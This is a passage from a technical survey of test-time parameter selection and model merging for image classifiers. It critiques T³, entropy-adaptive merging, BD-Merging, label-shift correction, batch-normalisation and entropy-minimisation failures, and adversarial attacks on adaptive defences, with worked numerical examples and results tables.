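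This example uses invented predictions. For scan A, the average prediction is 0.45 for "ill" and 0.55 for "healthy". The two KL terms are 0.127 and 0.138, and JS is half their sum, about 0.13.

| Scan | General network: probability of illness | Expert: probability of illness | JS | λ before the confidence step | λ after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
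| C | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The per-input version builds a different network for each scan. The per-batch version averages the last column and uses the result, λ = 0.53, for all four scans.

In this example, the confidence step has much more influence than the divergence. If the expert is confidently wrong about scan C, the method uses the expert alone. The divergence cannot prevent this because it is symmetric, so C and D have the same JS divergence even though a different network is confident in each. Imam and colleagues are also inconsistent about which network should get more weight when the two disagree. Their formula shifts weight towards the expert, but their abstract describes falling back on the general network when the data drift.

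The experiments may have used a steeper function than the printed one. Removing the confidence step reduced average accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but with the printed formula, removing it would leave every mixture close to the plain average of the two networks, which is far less accurate than T³.

Imam and colleagues tested T³ on four types of medical image. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over images from a new source, noisy images and pixelated images.

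| | General network | Expert | Plain average of weights | T³ per input | T³ per batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 13.31 | 61.23 | 15.40 | 60.90 | 61.36 |
| Breast images | 54.72 | 68.63 | 63.70 | 68.45 | 68.94 |
| Photographs of the retina | 55.09 | 43.60 | 55.36 | 56.65 | 55.78 |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 29.10 | 46.60 | 32.82 | 46.20 | 46.61 |
| Mean | 38.05 | 55.01 | 41.82 | 58.05 | 58.17 |

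T³ is 16 points more accurate than plain averaging but only three points more accurate than the expert. Nearly all of that three-point gain comes from retinal photographs, and on the other image types T³ is about as accurate as the expert. Using the general network for retinal photographs and the expert for everything else would average 57.89%. That is oracle selection, but it involves only one decision per image type, so these results are weak evidence for mixing or for choosing separately for each input.

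The comparison with *DaWin* (2024), an earlier method that sets the weight from the ratio of the two networks' entropies, is also doubtful. The ratio, as Imam and colleagues print it, gives more weight to the less confident network. This could explain why their version of DaWin classifies only 16.87% of ordinary blood-cell images correctly, close to the general network's 16.16% and far below the expert's 98.68%.

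### Entropy-adaptive merging across medical domains

Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Mean is the Mirage*, consider several hospitals that each fine-tune the same pretrained network on private data. A new hospital receives these networks and has to classify unlabelled images as they arrive. For each batch, the method computes the average entropy Eₖ of every network's predictions and sets

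λₖ = (1/Eₖ) / Σⱼ (1/Eⱼ)

Two networks with average entropies of 0.2 and 0.6 would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

The final layer, or classification head, gets its own mixing weights. The rest of each network starts from shared pretrained weights, but the heads start from random ones, and Ambekar and colleagues found angles above 80° between some of them. Averaging two weight vectors of equal length at an angle ϑ multiplies their length by cos(ϑ/2), a loss of 23% at 80°. To avoid this, the method picks a reference network whose predictions are confident and stay stable when the images are slightly altered, then concentrates the head's mixing weights on networks whose entropy is close to that of the reference. A moving average smooths the mixing weights from batch to batch.

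The method was tested on five medical and four natural-image datasets, each time by holding out one domain and merging networks trained on the others. It was more accurate than fixed averaging by an average of 2.5 points with one size of vision transformer and 2.6 points with another. The gains ranged from 0.05 points on one tumour dataset to 6.3 points on photographs from wildlife cameras.

Only one of the medical datasets, a set of retinal photographs, has different medical centres as its domains, and the method gained 2.8 and 2.9 points on it. The domains of the others are tumour types, cancer types, the direction of a CT slice, and artefacts such as hairs in the picture. The dataset divided by cancer type has a natural joint shift, because scanners and stains, the share of tumour images and the appearance of tumours all vary between cancer types. The method gained 4.4 and 1.5 points on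 that dataset, but the test cannot show which of these shifts it handled.

On the medical datasets, entropy-adaptive merging beats an ensemble by about 1.1 points, half its advantage over fixed averaging. But it is no faster than the ensemble, because it has to run all K networks on each batch to measure their entropies and then run the merged network. Ambekar and colleagues themselves regard the reliance on entropy under severe shifts as a limitation.

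### BD-Merging: a router trained on uncertainty

Xie and Lyu (2026), in *BD-Merging*, train a small network, called a router, to set the weights for each input. It works as follows:

1. An evidential output on top of the pretrained network estimates the evidence for every class of every task.
2. For each unlabelled training image, the method finds other images with similar features and scores how much their evidence conflicts with its own.
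3. The router reads the pretrained network's features and outputs one weight per network, or one per layer of each network.
4. Training lowers the entropy of the merged network's predictions. It also brings the outputs for images with consistent evidence closer together and pushes those with conflicting evidence apart.

The router is trained on unlabelled images separate from the test set, so it stays fixed during use. The method needs such images from every task in advance, whereas T³ and entropy-adaptive merging need only the inputs they receive at test time.

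Xie and Lyu used the same eight tasks as *AdaMerging*. They corrupted a fifth of the test images with one or more effects, including noise, blur, fog and compression. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which they merged networks for four tasks and tested the merged network on four others. All figures are average accuracy in percent.

| | Clean images | One corruption | One to five | One to eight | Unseen tasks |
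|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | – | – | – | – | 56.99 |
| Fixed equal weights (task arithmetic) | 69.09 | 64.07 | 60.30 | 57.50 | 49.57 |
| AdaMerging, layer-wise | 74.33 | 69.00 | 64.46 | 61.22 | 49.83 |
| BD-Merging, layer-wise | 87.15 | 83.31 | 78.78 | 75.36 | 55.01 |

BD-Merging outperforms fixed weights by 18.1 points on clean images and 18.5 points on images with up to five corruptions, so most of its advantage has little to do with the corruptions. A router that can distinguish digits from satellite images can pick the right network for most inputs, which would explain the gain on clean images. Without the router, its accuracy falls to 78.31% on clean images and 67.25% with up to five corruptions.

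The table also understates the harm, because four fifths of the images in each test are clean. If accuracy on clean images stayed at 87.15%, accuracy on corrupted ones must have been about 45% with up to five corruptions and 28% with up to eight. The corresponding figures for fixed weights are 25% and 11%.

On unseen tasks, the pretrained network beats every merging method in the comparison. The best weights for such a task may all be close to zero, but the router's weights always sum to 1, so the router cannot reproduce the pretrained network. Yang, Wang and colleagues reported that AdaMerging was 4.4% to 9.1% better on unseen tasks than two other merging methods, but in this comparison it is only 0.3 points better than fixed weights and seven points worse than the pretrained network.

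The experiments apparently did not combine corruption with unseen tasks. In the test on unseen tasks, BD-Merging scored 97.1% on EuroSAT's satellite images, one of its four familiar tasks. This is close to the 97.8% it scored on clean EuroSAT images in the main experiment and far above the 83.0% it scored with up to five corruptions.

### Updating all the weights instead

All these methods are restricted to mixtures of the available networks. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this restriction helps. They merged CLIP networks for nine tasks, then used 1,000 unlabelled test images per task either to tune the mixing weights or to update every parameter of the merged network by gradient descent.

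| Accuracy in percent | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMerging, one weight per network | 62.21 | 66.80 | 76.63 |
| AdaMerging, one weight per layer of each network | 75.67 | 79.67 | 87.42 |
| DivMerge, one weight per network | 65.43 | 69.62 | 78.49 |
| DivMerge, one weight per layer of each network | 80.56 | 84.48 | 89.90 |
| Gradient descent on all parameters | 82.43 | 85.51 | 88.15 |

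The gap between the first and last rows is 20.2 points on the smallest network, 18.7 on the middle one and 11.5 on the largest. But the rows differ in both the parameters tuned and the training objective. AdaMerging tunes only the mixing weights and lowers entropy, while the full update trains the merged network to reproduce the predictions of the specialist for each image's task. DivMerge also tunes only the mixing weights, but it learns from the specialists, so comparing it with the full update better isolates the effect of tuning only those weights.

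On the smallest network, using separate weights for each layer accounts for 13.5 points of the 20.2-point gain in accuracy. Learning from the specialists adds 4.9 points, and letting all the parameters change adds the remaining 1.9. On the largest network, letting all the parameters change lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, which Yang, Huang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Mixing with a single weight per network is the most restrictive option, and it clearly excludes much better parameter sets. A compressed parameter subspace has the same restriction, so even a perfect search of it could miss a better parameter set nearby. Mixing each layer separately removes most of this limitation and still leaves only a small number of weights to adjust.

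This experiment mainly shows how to build a better single compromise from several networks, as intended. It is less informative about how to choose the right network for an unknown shift, because the full update needs to know which task each image belongs to in order to consult the right specialist. A system with that information could simply use the specialist.

Updating all the parameters also has drawbacks. A provider that serves twenty hospitals would have to store twenty complete networks, losing the storage savings of mixing. The full update is also more sensitive to the learning rate. In related tests with labelled data on the smallest network, raising the learning rate tenfold from its best value reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 72.0%. Accuracy after tuning the mixing weights stayed within 0.3 points of 65% over a thousandfold range of learning rates. This difference in sensitivity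 matters because a system without labels cannot check which learning rate works. With only two tasks and very few labelled examples, the full update did worse than a simple search over mixing weights.

For the vision networks, gradient descent on the mixing weights took longer than gradient descent on all the parameters, partly because it ran for up to 20 epochs instead of ten. Both compute gradients through the whole network, and updating all the parameters needs only slightly more memory. Methods that use no gradients, such as T³ and entropy-adaptive merging, save more computation. Even so, *ACE-Merging* (2026) lists extra computation during use and the need for representative test data as drawbacks of adaptive merging in general.

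### One choice per input, per batch or per distribution

A method that chooses parameters for each input can respond to a stream in which every image has a different shift. But it relies on a single prediction from each network, and using a separate merged network for every image is slow. In the T³ experiments, the per-input version took at least 3,800 seconds, compared with 124 for batches of 32 and 41 for a single network. Computing the weights in advance reduced the per-input time to at least 1,260 seconds and the batched time to 42, but this requires having the test images beforehand and still running both networks on them.

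Choosing the mixing weights once for each batch averages out some of the noise. Imam and colleagues tried batch sizes from 1 to 256, and mean accuracy varied only between 57.2% and 58.7%, with no clear trend. However, each of their test sets contained a single kind of shift, so even in large batches, one set of weights never had to suit several kinds of shift.

A batch that mixes domains can remove all the benefit of adapting the weights. Suppose one network suits scanner A and another suits scanner B, and each has an average entropy of 0.1 on images from its own scanner and 0.9 on images from the other. For a batch from scanner A, entropy-adaptive merging gives the matching network a weight of 0.9. For a batch with equal numbers from both scanners, both networks have an average entropy of 0.5, so they get equal weights, which is the fixed average the method was meant to improve on. Ambekar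 and colleagues motivate their method with mixed batches, but in their main experiments all the images in a batch come from the same held-out domain.

The four invented scans have the same problem. The expert suits scan C and something close to the general network suits scan D, but the batch average of 0.53 gives both scans a mixture near the midpoint. If the loss is high between the two networks, this mixture may do worse than either of them. Grouping the images by their individual weights and merging one network per group would give each image a mixture much closer to its own weight, without building a network for every image.

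AdaMerging chooses the mixing weights once for a whole collection of test data. This provides the most data for setting the weights, but the developer has to collect the data first, and the weights become outdated if the distribution changes. DaWin allows an intermediate scheme. It sets a weight for each input but can correct unstable estimates with an offset for each domain if all the test inputs are available at once.

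Choosing mixing weights for each image, rather than for a whole batch, helps when the images have different shifts. It does not by itself help when one image has several shifts, such as a rotated scan from a new machine. The best choice for that image may be a mixture unlike any specialist, and every specialist's confidence may be a poor guide to it. The images with up to eight corruptions in the BD-Merging experiments come closest to this case. Even with weights chosen for each image, accuracy on the corrupted images was roughly 28%.

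## Changed class proportions and what they do to test-time methods

Most signals used to set mixing weights without labels are averages over a batch, such as the average entropy of the predictions. These averages change when the images look different, but also when the class proportions change. A method that treats every such change as a domain shift will respond to a higher proportion of sick patients during an epidemic as if the hospital had changed scanners. If only the class proportions have changed, a much simpler response is enough.

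### Correcting for known class proportions

Under label shift in the standard sense, p(x|y) is the same in the source and target data. Bayes' rule then gives

q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

Substituting the second line into the first gives

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · [q(y) / p(y)] · [p(x) / q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it only rescales the result:

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · q(y) / p(y)

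Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients gives a probability of 0.7 for disease, but only 10% of the new patients are ill. The score for "ill" becomes 0.7 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.14, and the score for "healthy" becomes 0.3 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.54. Dividing by their sum gives a probability of disease of 0.14/0.68, or 0.21. At this prevalence, the network's original output must exceed 0.9 before "ill" is the better guess.

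In a network that ends in a softmax, the usual step for turning scores into probabilities, the correction adds ln(q(y)/p(y)) to each class's bias in the last layer. Correcting for pure label shift therefore changes only one number per class.

Correcting for a change in class proportions lowers accuracy when the proportions have not changed. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a network trained on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Dividing out the source proportions raised accuracy when the test classes were roughly equal in size, but lowered it when the test stream kept the original imbalance.

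### Estimating the proportions from unlabelled data

The confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues counts how often the network predicts each class and corrects the counts for its known errors. With two classes, let s be the share of ill patients whom the network flags as ill in held-out source data, f the share of healthy patients whom it flags, and r the share of all new patients whom it flags. Then r = s·q(ill) + f·(1 − q(ill)), so

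q(ill) = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a network flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If these rates still hold and it flags 24% of new patients, then (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 20% of the new patients are ill. With more than two classes, the division becomes the inversion of the confusion matrix. The method works even if the network is biased or badly calibrated, as long as this matrix is invertible. But *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out that inversion can greatly amplify small errors in the matrix. Errors in the share of patients flagged can grow too. If a poor network flags 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, an error of one percentage point in that share becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

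The other standard method is expectation maximisation (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed for this purpose in 2002:

1. Start with the source proportions as the estimate.
2. Correct every prediction with the formula above, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

In the earlier example, a shadow appears in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and the share of ill patients falls from half to one in ten. EM's estimate of that share starts at 50%, moves to 24.4%, 16.2% and 13.2%, and converges to the correct 10%.

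EM uses the predicted probabilities themselves, so they have to be accurate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore combines it with a calibration step that rescales the network's scores and adds a learned bias for each class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes this combination as consistently better than the confusion-matrix methods. It also introduces an estimator that starts with the most confident predictions and works down the list, using the class counts so far to correct each next prediction. This estimator needs a weaker form of calibration and consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only under pure label shift.

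All these estimators can fail when p(x|y) has also changed. Under label shift, s and f stay fixed, as *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) explains, but a new scanner can change both. Suppose 10% of patients are ill before and after the hospital replaces its scanner, but the new images raise f from 0.1 to 0.3. The network now flags 35% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 36%. The correction then multiplies every patient's odds of illness by five, although the network was already raising too many false alarms. Garg and colleagues list the mathematical analysis of these estimators in such cases as an open problem.

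### Why recomputed batch normalisation breaks

According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the most widely studied setting in test-time adaptation is a change in the inputs, such as image corruption, a new sensor or a new style. One of the simplest methods for this setting is to recompute batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer transforms each channel h (one of the layer's features) as follows:

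h′ = γ (h − μ) / σ + β

Here γ and β are learned parameters, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. A network normally keeps μ and σ from training. Test-time batch normalisation recomputes them from the current test batch. If a new scanner adds a constant to a channel, subtracting the new mean removes that constant.

But the mean also depends on the class proportions. Suppose a channel averages 2 for class A and 0 for class B. In a balanced batch, the mean is 1, so centring puts class A at +1 and class B at −1. If 90% of the batch is class A, the mean is 1.8, so centring puts class A at +0.2 and class B at −1.8. If a later layer separates the classes at zero, and values within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of class A on the correct side falls from 98% to 66%. Dividing by σ doesn't help, because it leaves the signs unchanged.

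A balanced batch from a scanner that adds 0.8 to the channel also has a mean of 1.8. Subtracting 1.8 is correct only for the balanced batch, but the mean alone is not enough to distinguish it from the skewed one.

In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) found that recomputing the normalization statistics cut accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images from 95.0% to 19.9% when all the images in a batch came from one class. On ultrasound images from the hospital that had supplied the training data, recomputing them raised accuracy slightly, from 82.3% to 83.1%, when the batch had the original class mix, but cut it from 51.6% to 21.9% on healthy livers alone.

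The most common class loses the most accuracy because its own average contributes most to the mean that the normalization layer subtracts. Later normalization layers reduce accuracy more than early ones because the classes are more clearly separated there.

### Adapting only selected channels

The remedy of Vianna and colleagues, Hybrid-TTN, recomputes the statistics only for channels that depend little on the class:

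1. Before deployment, pass labelled source images of one class at a time through the network. For each channel, compute (μ − μ_c)² + (σ − σ_c)², where μ_c and σ_c are the statistics for class c alone.
2. Add up these scores over the classes, weighting each class by its assumed share of the test batch. Start with equal shares.
3. In each layer, keep the source statistics for the highest-scoring channels and recompute the rest. The protected share rises from 0% in the first normalisation layer to 100% in the last.
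4. Use the resulting predictions to estimate the class shares, then repeat steps 2 and 3 once.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 batches of 500 images, divided equally among the classes present in each batch. The corrupted images are at the highest of five severity levels.

| Classes in the batch | Clean, no adaptation | Clean, all channels | Clean, selected channels | Corrupted, no adaptation | Corrupted, all channels | Corrupted, selected channels |
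|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 19.9 | 87.0 | 59.2 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 95.2 | 62.8 | 91.9 | 55.4 | 51.9 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 94.9 | 79.7 | 92.7 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 53.1 | 78.3 | 76.2 |

Selecting channels works best when both shifts are present. With three classes and severe corruption, it gains 17 points over the unadapted network, while full recomputation loses 3.5. It loses two points on corrupted images with all ten classes, and it is still worse than no adaptation when the images are clean. On ImageNet batches from a single class, it does worse than the unadapted network at every level of corruption.

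Errors in the method's estimate of the class shares reduce its accuracy. On severely corrupted single-class batches, accuracy was 57.9% with equal assumed shares, 63.0% with estimated shares and 67.3% with the true ones. With the same architecture on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.4% with estimated shares and 37.7% with the true ones.

Vianna and colleagues also tested a natural joint shift. They trained a network on ultrasound images from one hospital, where 84% showed fatty livers, and tested it on 550 images from another, where 69% did. Full recomputation did best, with 82.1%, compared with 77.4% for recomputing only selected channels and 76.5% without adaptation. Selection had a large advantage only in an artificial test set of healthy livers, where it reached 63.6%, compared with 22.7% for full recomputation. A moderate change in class proportions may therefore not justify adapting only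 some channels.

### How entropy minimisation collapses

Entropy minimisation adjusts some of a network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. The best-known version, TENT, recomputes batch normalisation and also trains γ and β. With two classes, let a be the log-odds of class A, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The entropy H then has the derivative

dH/da = −a p (1 − p)

A step of gradient descent thus increases the magnitude of a and keeps its sign. A parameter shared by many inputs, such as the bias of class A, moves according to the average of a p (1 − p) over the batch.

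Suppose 90% of the test inputs belong to class A and have a = +3, while the other 10% belong to class B and have a = −3. Every prediction is correct. The inputs from class A push the shared bias up nine times as hard as those from class B push it down, so the bias rises. Some increase is right, since for a network trained on balanced classes, the correction for class proportions would add ln 9, or 2.2, which leaves class B at −0.8 and still correctly classified. But entropy minimisation keeps raising the bias beyond that, because the average push stays positive until the bias reaches 3, where the inputs from class B cross zero and begin to push it up too. The network eventually predicts A with near certainty for every input, which gives an entropy close to zero.

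Collapse can occur even with balanced classes. With equal numbers of inputs at +1 and −1, a small disturbance of the bias grows, whereas with inputs at +3 and −3 it dies out. Predictions tend to be less certain on corrupted images, so domain shift makes collapse more likely even if the class proportions stay the same.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces the failure to the network's internal features. Under distribution shift, the feature clusters of different classes merge, and entropy minimisation then compresses the merged region as if it were one dominant class. The paper's remedy balances the contributions of the predicted classes, but its estimate of their proportions may become less accurate under imbalanced label shift. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar failure in networks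 that mark each pixel as object or background. If either covers most of the image, entropy minimisation can amplify its dominance until the marked outline is useless.

The experiments of Vianna and colleagues are weak evidence of this mechanism. TENT reached only 19.8% accuracy on clean single-class batches, but recomputing the normalisation alone had already lowered accuracy to 19.9%.

### Recent methods under both shifts at once

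Vision transformers do not use batch normalisation, so the effect of self-training is easier to see in them. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) adapted one to 15 types of corruption from ImageNet-C in sequence, at the highest severity. For each type, 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so 5% of the classes supplied 84% of the images. The 50 common classes changed with every corruption.

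In their baseline, a slowly changing teacher copy of the network labels the images, and a student copy learns from these labels. Their method, SCALAR, keeps a window of recent teacher predictions (1,024 on ImageNet-C). It rescales them repeatedly until each image's probabilities sum to 1 and each class's total is close to a chosen target, and the student learns partly from the rescaled predictions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the corrupted images, over three runs.

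| Speed of adaptation | Without SCALAR | SCALAR, equal class totals | SCALAR, true class totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 13.2 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Medium | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Slow | 52.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

Equal totals are far from the true ones for this stream, yet they work almost as well. SCALAR seems to help mainly by preventing collapse, which happened in two of the three fast runs without it. With each method at its best speed, SCALAR with equal totals beats the baseline by 4.6 points. Its bigger advantage is that a poor choice of speed does much less damage. When adaptation is already stable, equal totals can hurt slightly by keeping the network from specialising in the classes that are present.

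Other recent results use different networks and kinds of skew, so they do not give a single ranking of methods. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) also combines the ImageNet-C corruptions with extreme class imbalance. Its method, SAR², adds regularisation to entropy minimisation and had the highest average accuracy over the 15 corruptions among the methods compared.

Skewed class proportions can help some test-time methods. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tested streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together. Most methods stayed close to the unadapted network and got worse as the skew increased. StatA and MOON improved; they classify each batch jointly, so they can use its class mix as evidence. They reached 53.51% and 71.02%, respectively, when the classes arrived entirely separately.

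It is also useful to test an adaptation method on data where only the class proportions have changed, because there is no domain shift for the method to remove. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) includes such a test of its method, TALOR. When the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, TALOR changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### When the label and another attribute change together

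In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022) extend the correction for class proportions to some joint shifts. They add a nuisance attribute z, such as a patient's sex, and assume that p(x|y, z) stays fixed while the joint proportions p(y, z) may change in any way. This is label shift for the combined label (y, z). Under this assumption, p(x|y) can still change, because the mix of men and women among the ill may change.

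Suppose that 45% of source patients are ill men, 45% are healthy women, and 5% each are healthy men and ill women. An X-ray clearly shows a man, but the signs of disease are ambiguous. The best estimate of the probability that he is ill is 0.45/0.50, or 90%. At another hospital the proportions are reversed, with 5% ill men and 45% healthy men, so the best estimate is 10%. Half of the patients at each hospital are ill, so a correction for p(y) alone would change nothing. A network that ignored sex would estimate 50% at both.

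Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA) trains and calibrates a network to predict the pair (y, z). It then uses EM to estimate the new proportions of the pairs, corrects the predictions as before, and sums the probabilities over z.

Sun and colleagues tested TTLSA on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as the attribute. They trained with a strong correlation between the two and tested on 21 correlations that varied in strength and direction, with 512 images for each. TTLSA outperformed networks designed to ignore the attribute, and both outperformed networks trained in the ordinary way.

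On four other datasets, the benefit depended on the shift. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The second column shows how the largest label-attribute combination's share of the data changed.

| Dataset | Largest combination, source to target | Ordinary training | TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) | 73% to 39% | 93.19 | 95.23 |
| CelebA (hair colour and sex) | 44% to 49% | 95.93 | 95.55 |
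| MultiNLI (sentence pairs and negation) | 49% to 49% | 82.70 | 82.60 |
| CivilComments (abuse and mentions of minorities) | 55% to 65% | 88.00 | 85.03 |

TTLSA gains two points where the largest combination became much less common, and loses three where it became more common. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does better in the second case because it has specialised in that combination.

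TTLSA needs attribute labels during training, although a preliminary experiment gave good results with up to 90% of them missing. The scanner could serve as the attribute if the training data included images from it. A new scanner would change p(x|y, z), and Sun and colleagues say the method is unlikely to help with such changes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies a related special case of sparse joint shift, in which p(y|z) changes.

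### Selecting parameters when the class mix has changed

A selector that compares test data with each network's training data can pick the wrong network when class proportions change. Suppose a feature averages 2 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones on scanner A, and 3 and 1 on scanner B. Network A was trained on images from scanner A with 10% ill patients, so the feature's mean was 0.2. Network B was trained on images from scanner B with 20% ill patients, so the mean was 1.4. During an epidemic, scanner A produces a batch in which 60% of patients are ill. The batch mean is 1.2, much closer to 1.4 than to 0.2, so the selector picks network B. If that network separates ill from healthy at 2, halfway between its own class averages, it misses about half of the ill patients. The right choice was network A with corrected class proportions.

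A selector that allows for changed proportions but compares only means still cannot distinguish the scanners, because scanner B with 10% ill patients would also give a mean of 1.2. The full distribution is more informative, since the test values cluster around 0 and 2, whereas scanner B's would cluster around 1 and 3. A better selector might fit the class proportions separately for each candidate network, reweight that network's source data to those proportions, and check how well the result matches the whole distribution of test features. This still requires the new domain to resemble one of the old ones.

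Selection by entropy has a similar weakness. Suppose one network has an entropy of 0.1 on healthy patients and 0.5 on ill ones, and another has 0.3 on both. Under the inverse-entropy rule of Ambekar and colleagues, the first network's weight falls from 0.68 when 10% of patients are ill to 0.39 when 90% are, even if the scans within each group look the same as before. Averaging the entropy within each predicted class, and then across classes, would largely remove this effect if most predictions are correct.

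It therefore seems better to choose the parameters to suit the images' appearance and correct the class proportions separately. Garg and colleagues similarly resample the target data to balance the predicted classes, adapt the network, and then reweight its outputs. A compressed parameter subspace built from networks trained on balanced classes may not contain the last-layer biases needed during an epidemic, whereas correcting the outputs takes one multiplication per class.

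## When an attacker can influence the choice of parameters

A change in class proportions can make a selection method pick the wrong network by accident, and an attacker can cause the same error on purpose. With a fixed network, an attacker who alters an input x to x′ changes only the output f(θ; x′). If a rule s chooses the parameters from the test data, the output is

f(s(x′); x′)

so the altered input affects the model as well. If the rule examines a whole batch, the prediction for another person's image v is

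f(s(v, x′, …); v)

and the attacker can change it without touching v.

In the earlier example of Ambekar and colleagues' inverse-entropy rule, two networks with average entropies of 0.2 and 0.6 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the task has ten classes and an attacker supplies a fifth of the batch, with images that leave the first network almost undecided (an entropy of 2.2) and the second almost certain (an entropy of 0). The averages become 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.60 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the first network's weight drops to 0.44. If the first network was the right one for the ordinary images, the other users in the batch now get a worse mixture. A moving average over batches reduces this effect but extends it to later users. Choosing parameters separately for each image stops attackers from affecting other users, although they can still influence the choice for their own images.

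### Who moves first

Three kinds of evaluation address different parts of this problem.

| Evaluation | What the attacker does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | Computes perturbations against one fixed network and ignores the selection | Whether that network's errors carry over to the selected one |
| Attack on the rule | Computes perturbations against the candidates and the selection rule together | The robustness of the whole system |
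| Malicious inputs in a shared batch | Alters only their own inputs | Whether one user can change another's predictions |

The order of moves matters too. Suppose that one perturbation of an image fools only network A and another fools only network B. A developer who commits to either network loses to an attacker who knows which one it is. A developer who picks the network after seeing both the perturbed image and its true label never loses. In general,

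max over δ of min over λ of R(λ, δ) ≤ min over λ of max over δ of R(λ, δ)

where R(λ, δ) is the loss with mixing weights λ under perturbations δ. The left side is oracle selection on attacked data, and no real rule can have a lower worst-case loss. The right side is the best fixed mixture. A selection rule can do worse than either, because the attacker may steer it towards a weak candidate.

Datta and Shadbolt chose the best interpolated point in a compressed subspace after the attack, using its loss on labelled attacked images. Its 60.5% is therefore not comparable with the 50.0% of adversarial training, which fixes the parameters before the attack. The 47.7% at the subspace's centre is a fairer comparison, provided that the attack targeted the centre. This is unclear, because they computed attacks from the gradients of "the defender's model", which could mean the centre, an end-point or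 each candidate in turn.

Croce and colleagues come closer to preventing an attacker from influencing the parameters of their soups. They measured robustness with 40 steps of AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD. One soup used the same weights against all three attacks and withstood all of them on 42.0% of images. Its weights were the best of 21 sets tried on the attacked test set, but with 10,000 images, luck probably accounts for no more than about one percentage point of that result. Their separate soups for natural shifts used labelled images from each shift, but those tests involved no attacker. If a developer sets the weights on a trusted labelled sample and then keeps them, the soup is an ordinary fixed network, which test inputs cannot alter.

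### Nine adaptive defences, tested again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust themselves to each input. The attacker knew each defence and all its parameters. On CIFAR-10, none of the nine significantly improved on a fixed network, and four weakened the underlying network. The table covers the five defences whose underlying network was already robust, under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The first three columns of figures give accuracy in percent.

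| What the defence does | Original claim | New test | Fixed network alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Moves the image away from all classes at once | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Moves the image towards the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes the image look clean to a detector of attacks | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
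| Restores structure that natural images have | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |

The other four started from networks with accuracies under attack of 0% to 7.7% and raised them to between 3.7% and 33.7%, which is still much lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

The detector-based defence raised accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0% against perturbations computed against the fixed network, but accuracy fell to 43.8% when the researchers attacked the whole defended system. Some of the original tests were also too easy because a popular attack program returns the unaltered image whenever its attack fails, so most of the "attacked" images are clean when the network is robust. With properly altered images, the defence in the table's first row scored 52.2% instead of 60.9%.

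Seven of the nine defences change the image, and two change the network's internal activations. None chooses among complete parameter sets, so the results are only indirect evidence about parameter selection. But they show that a gain under a fixed attack can disappear, or become a loss, once the attacker accounts for the adaptation.

### Malicious inputs in a shared batch

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies a service that adapts one network to batches from many users. The attacker has a copy of the original network but does not know the adaptation method and cannot see or alter other users' images. The attacker tries to make the service assign a chosen class to any image that carries a trigger, while other predictions stay normal. The training data is clean, so the network has no backdoor until it adapts to the attacker's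 inputs.

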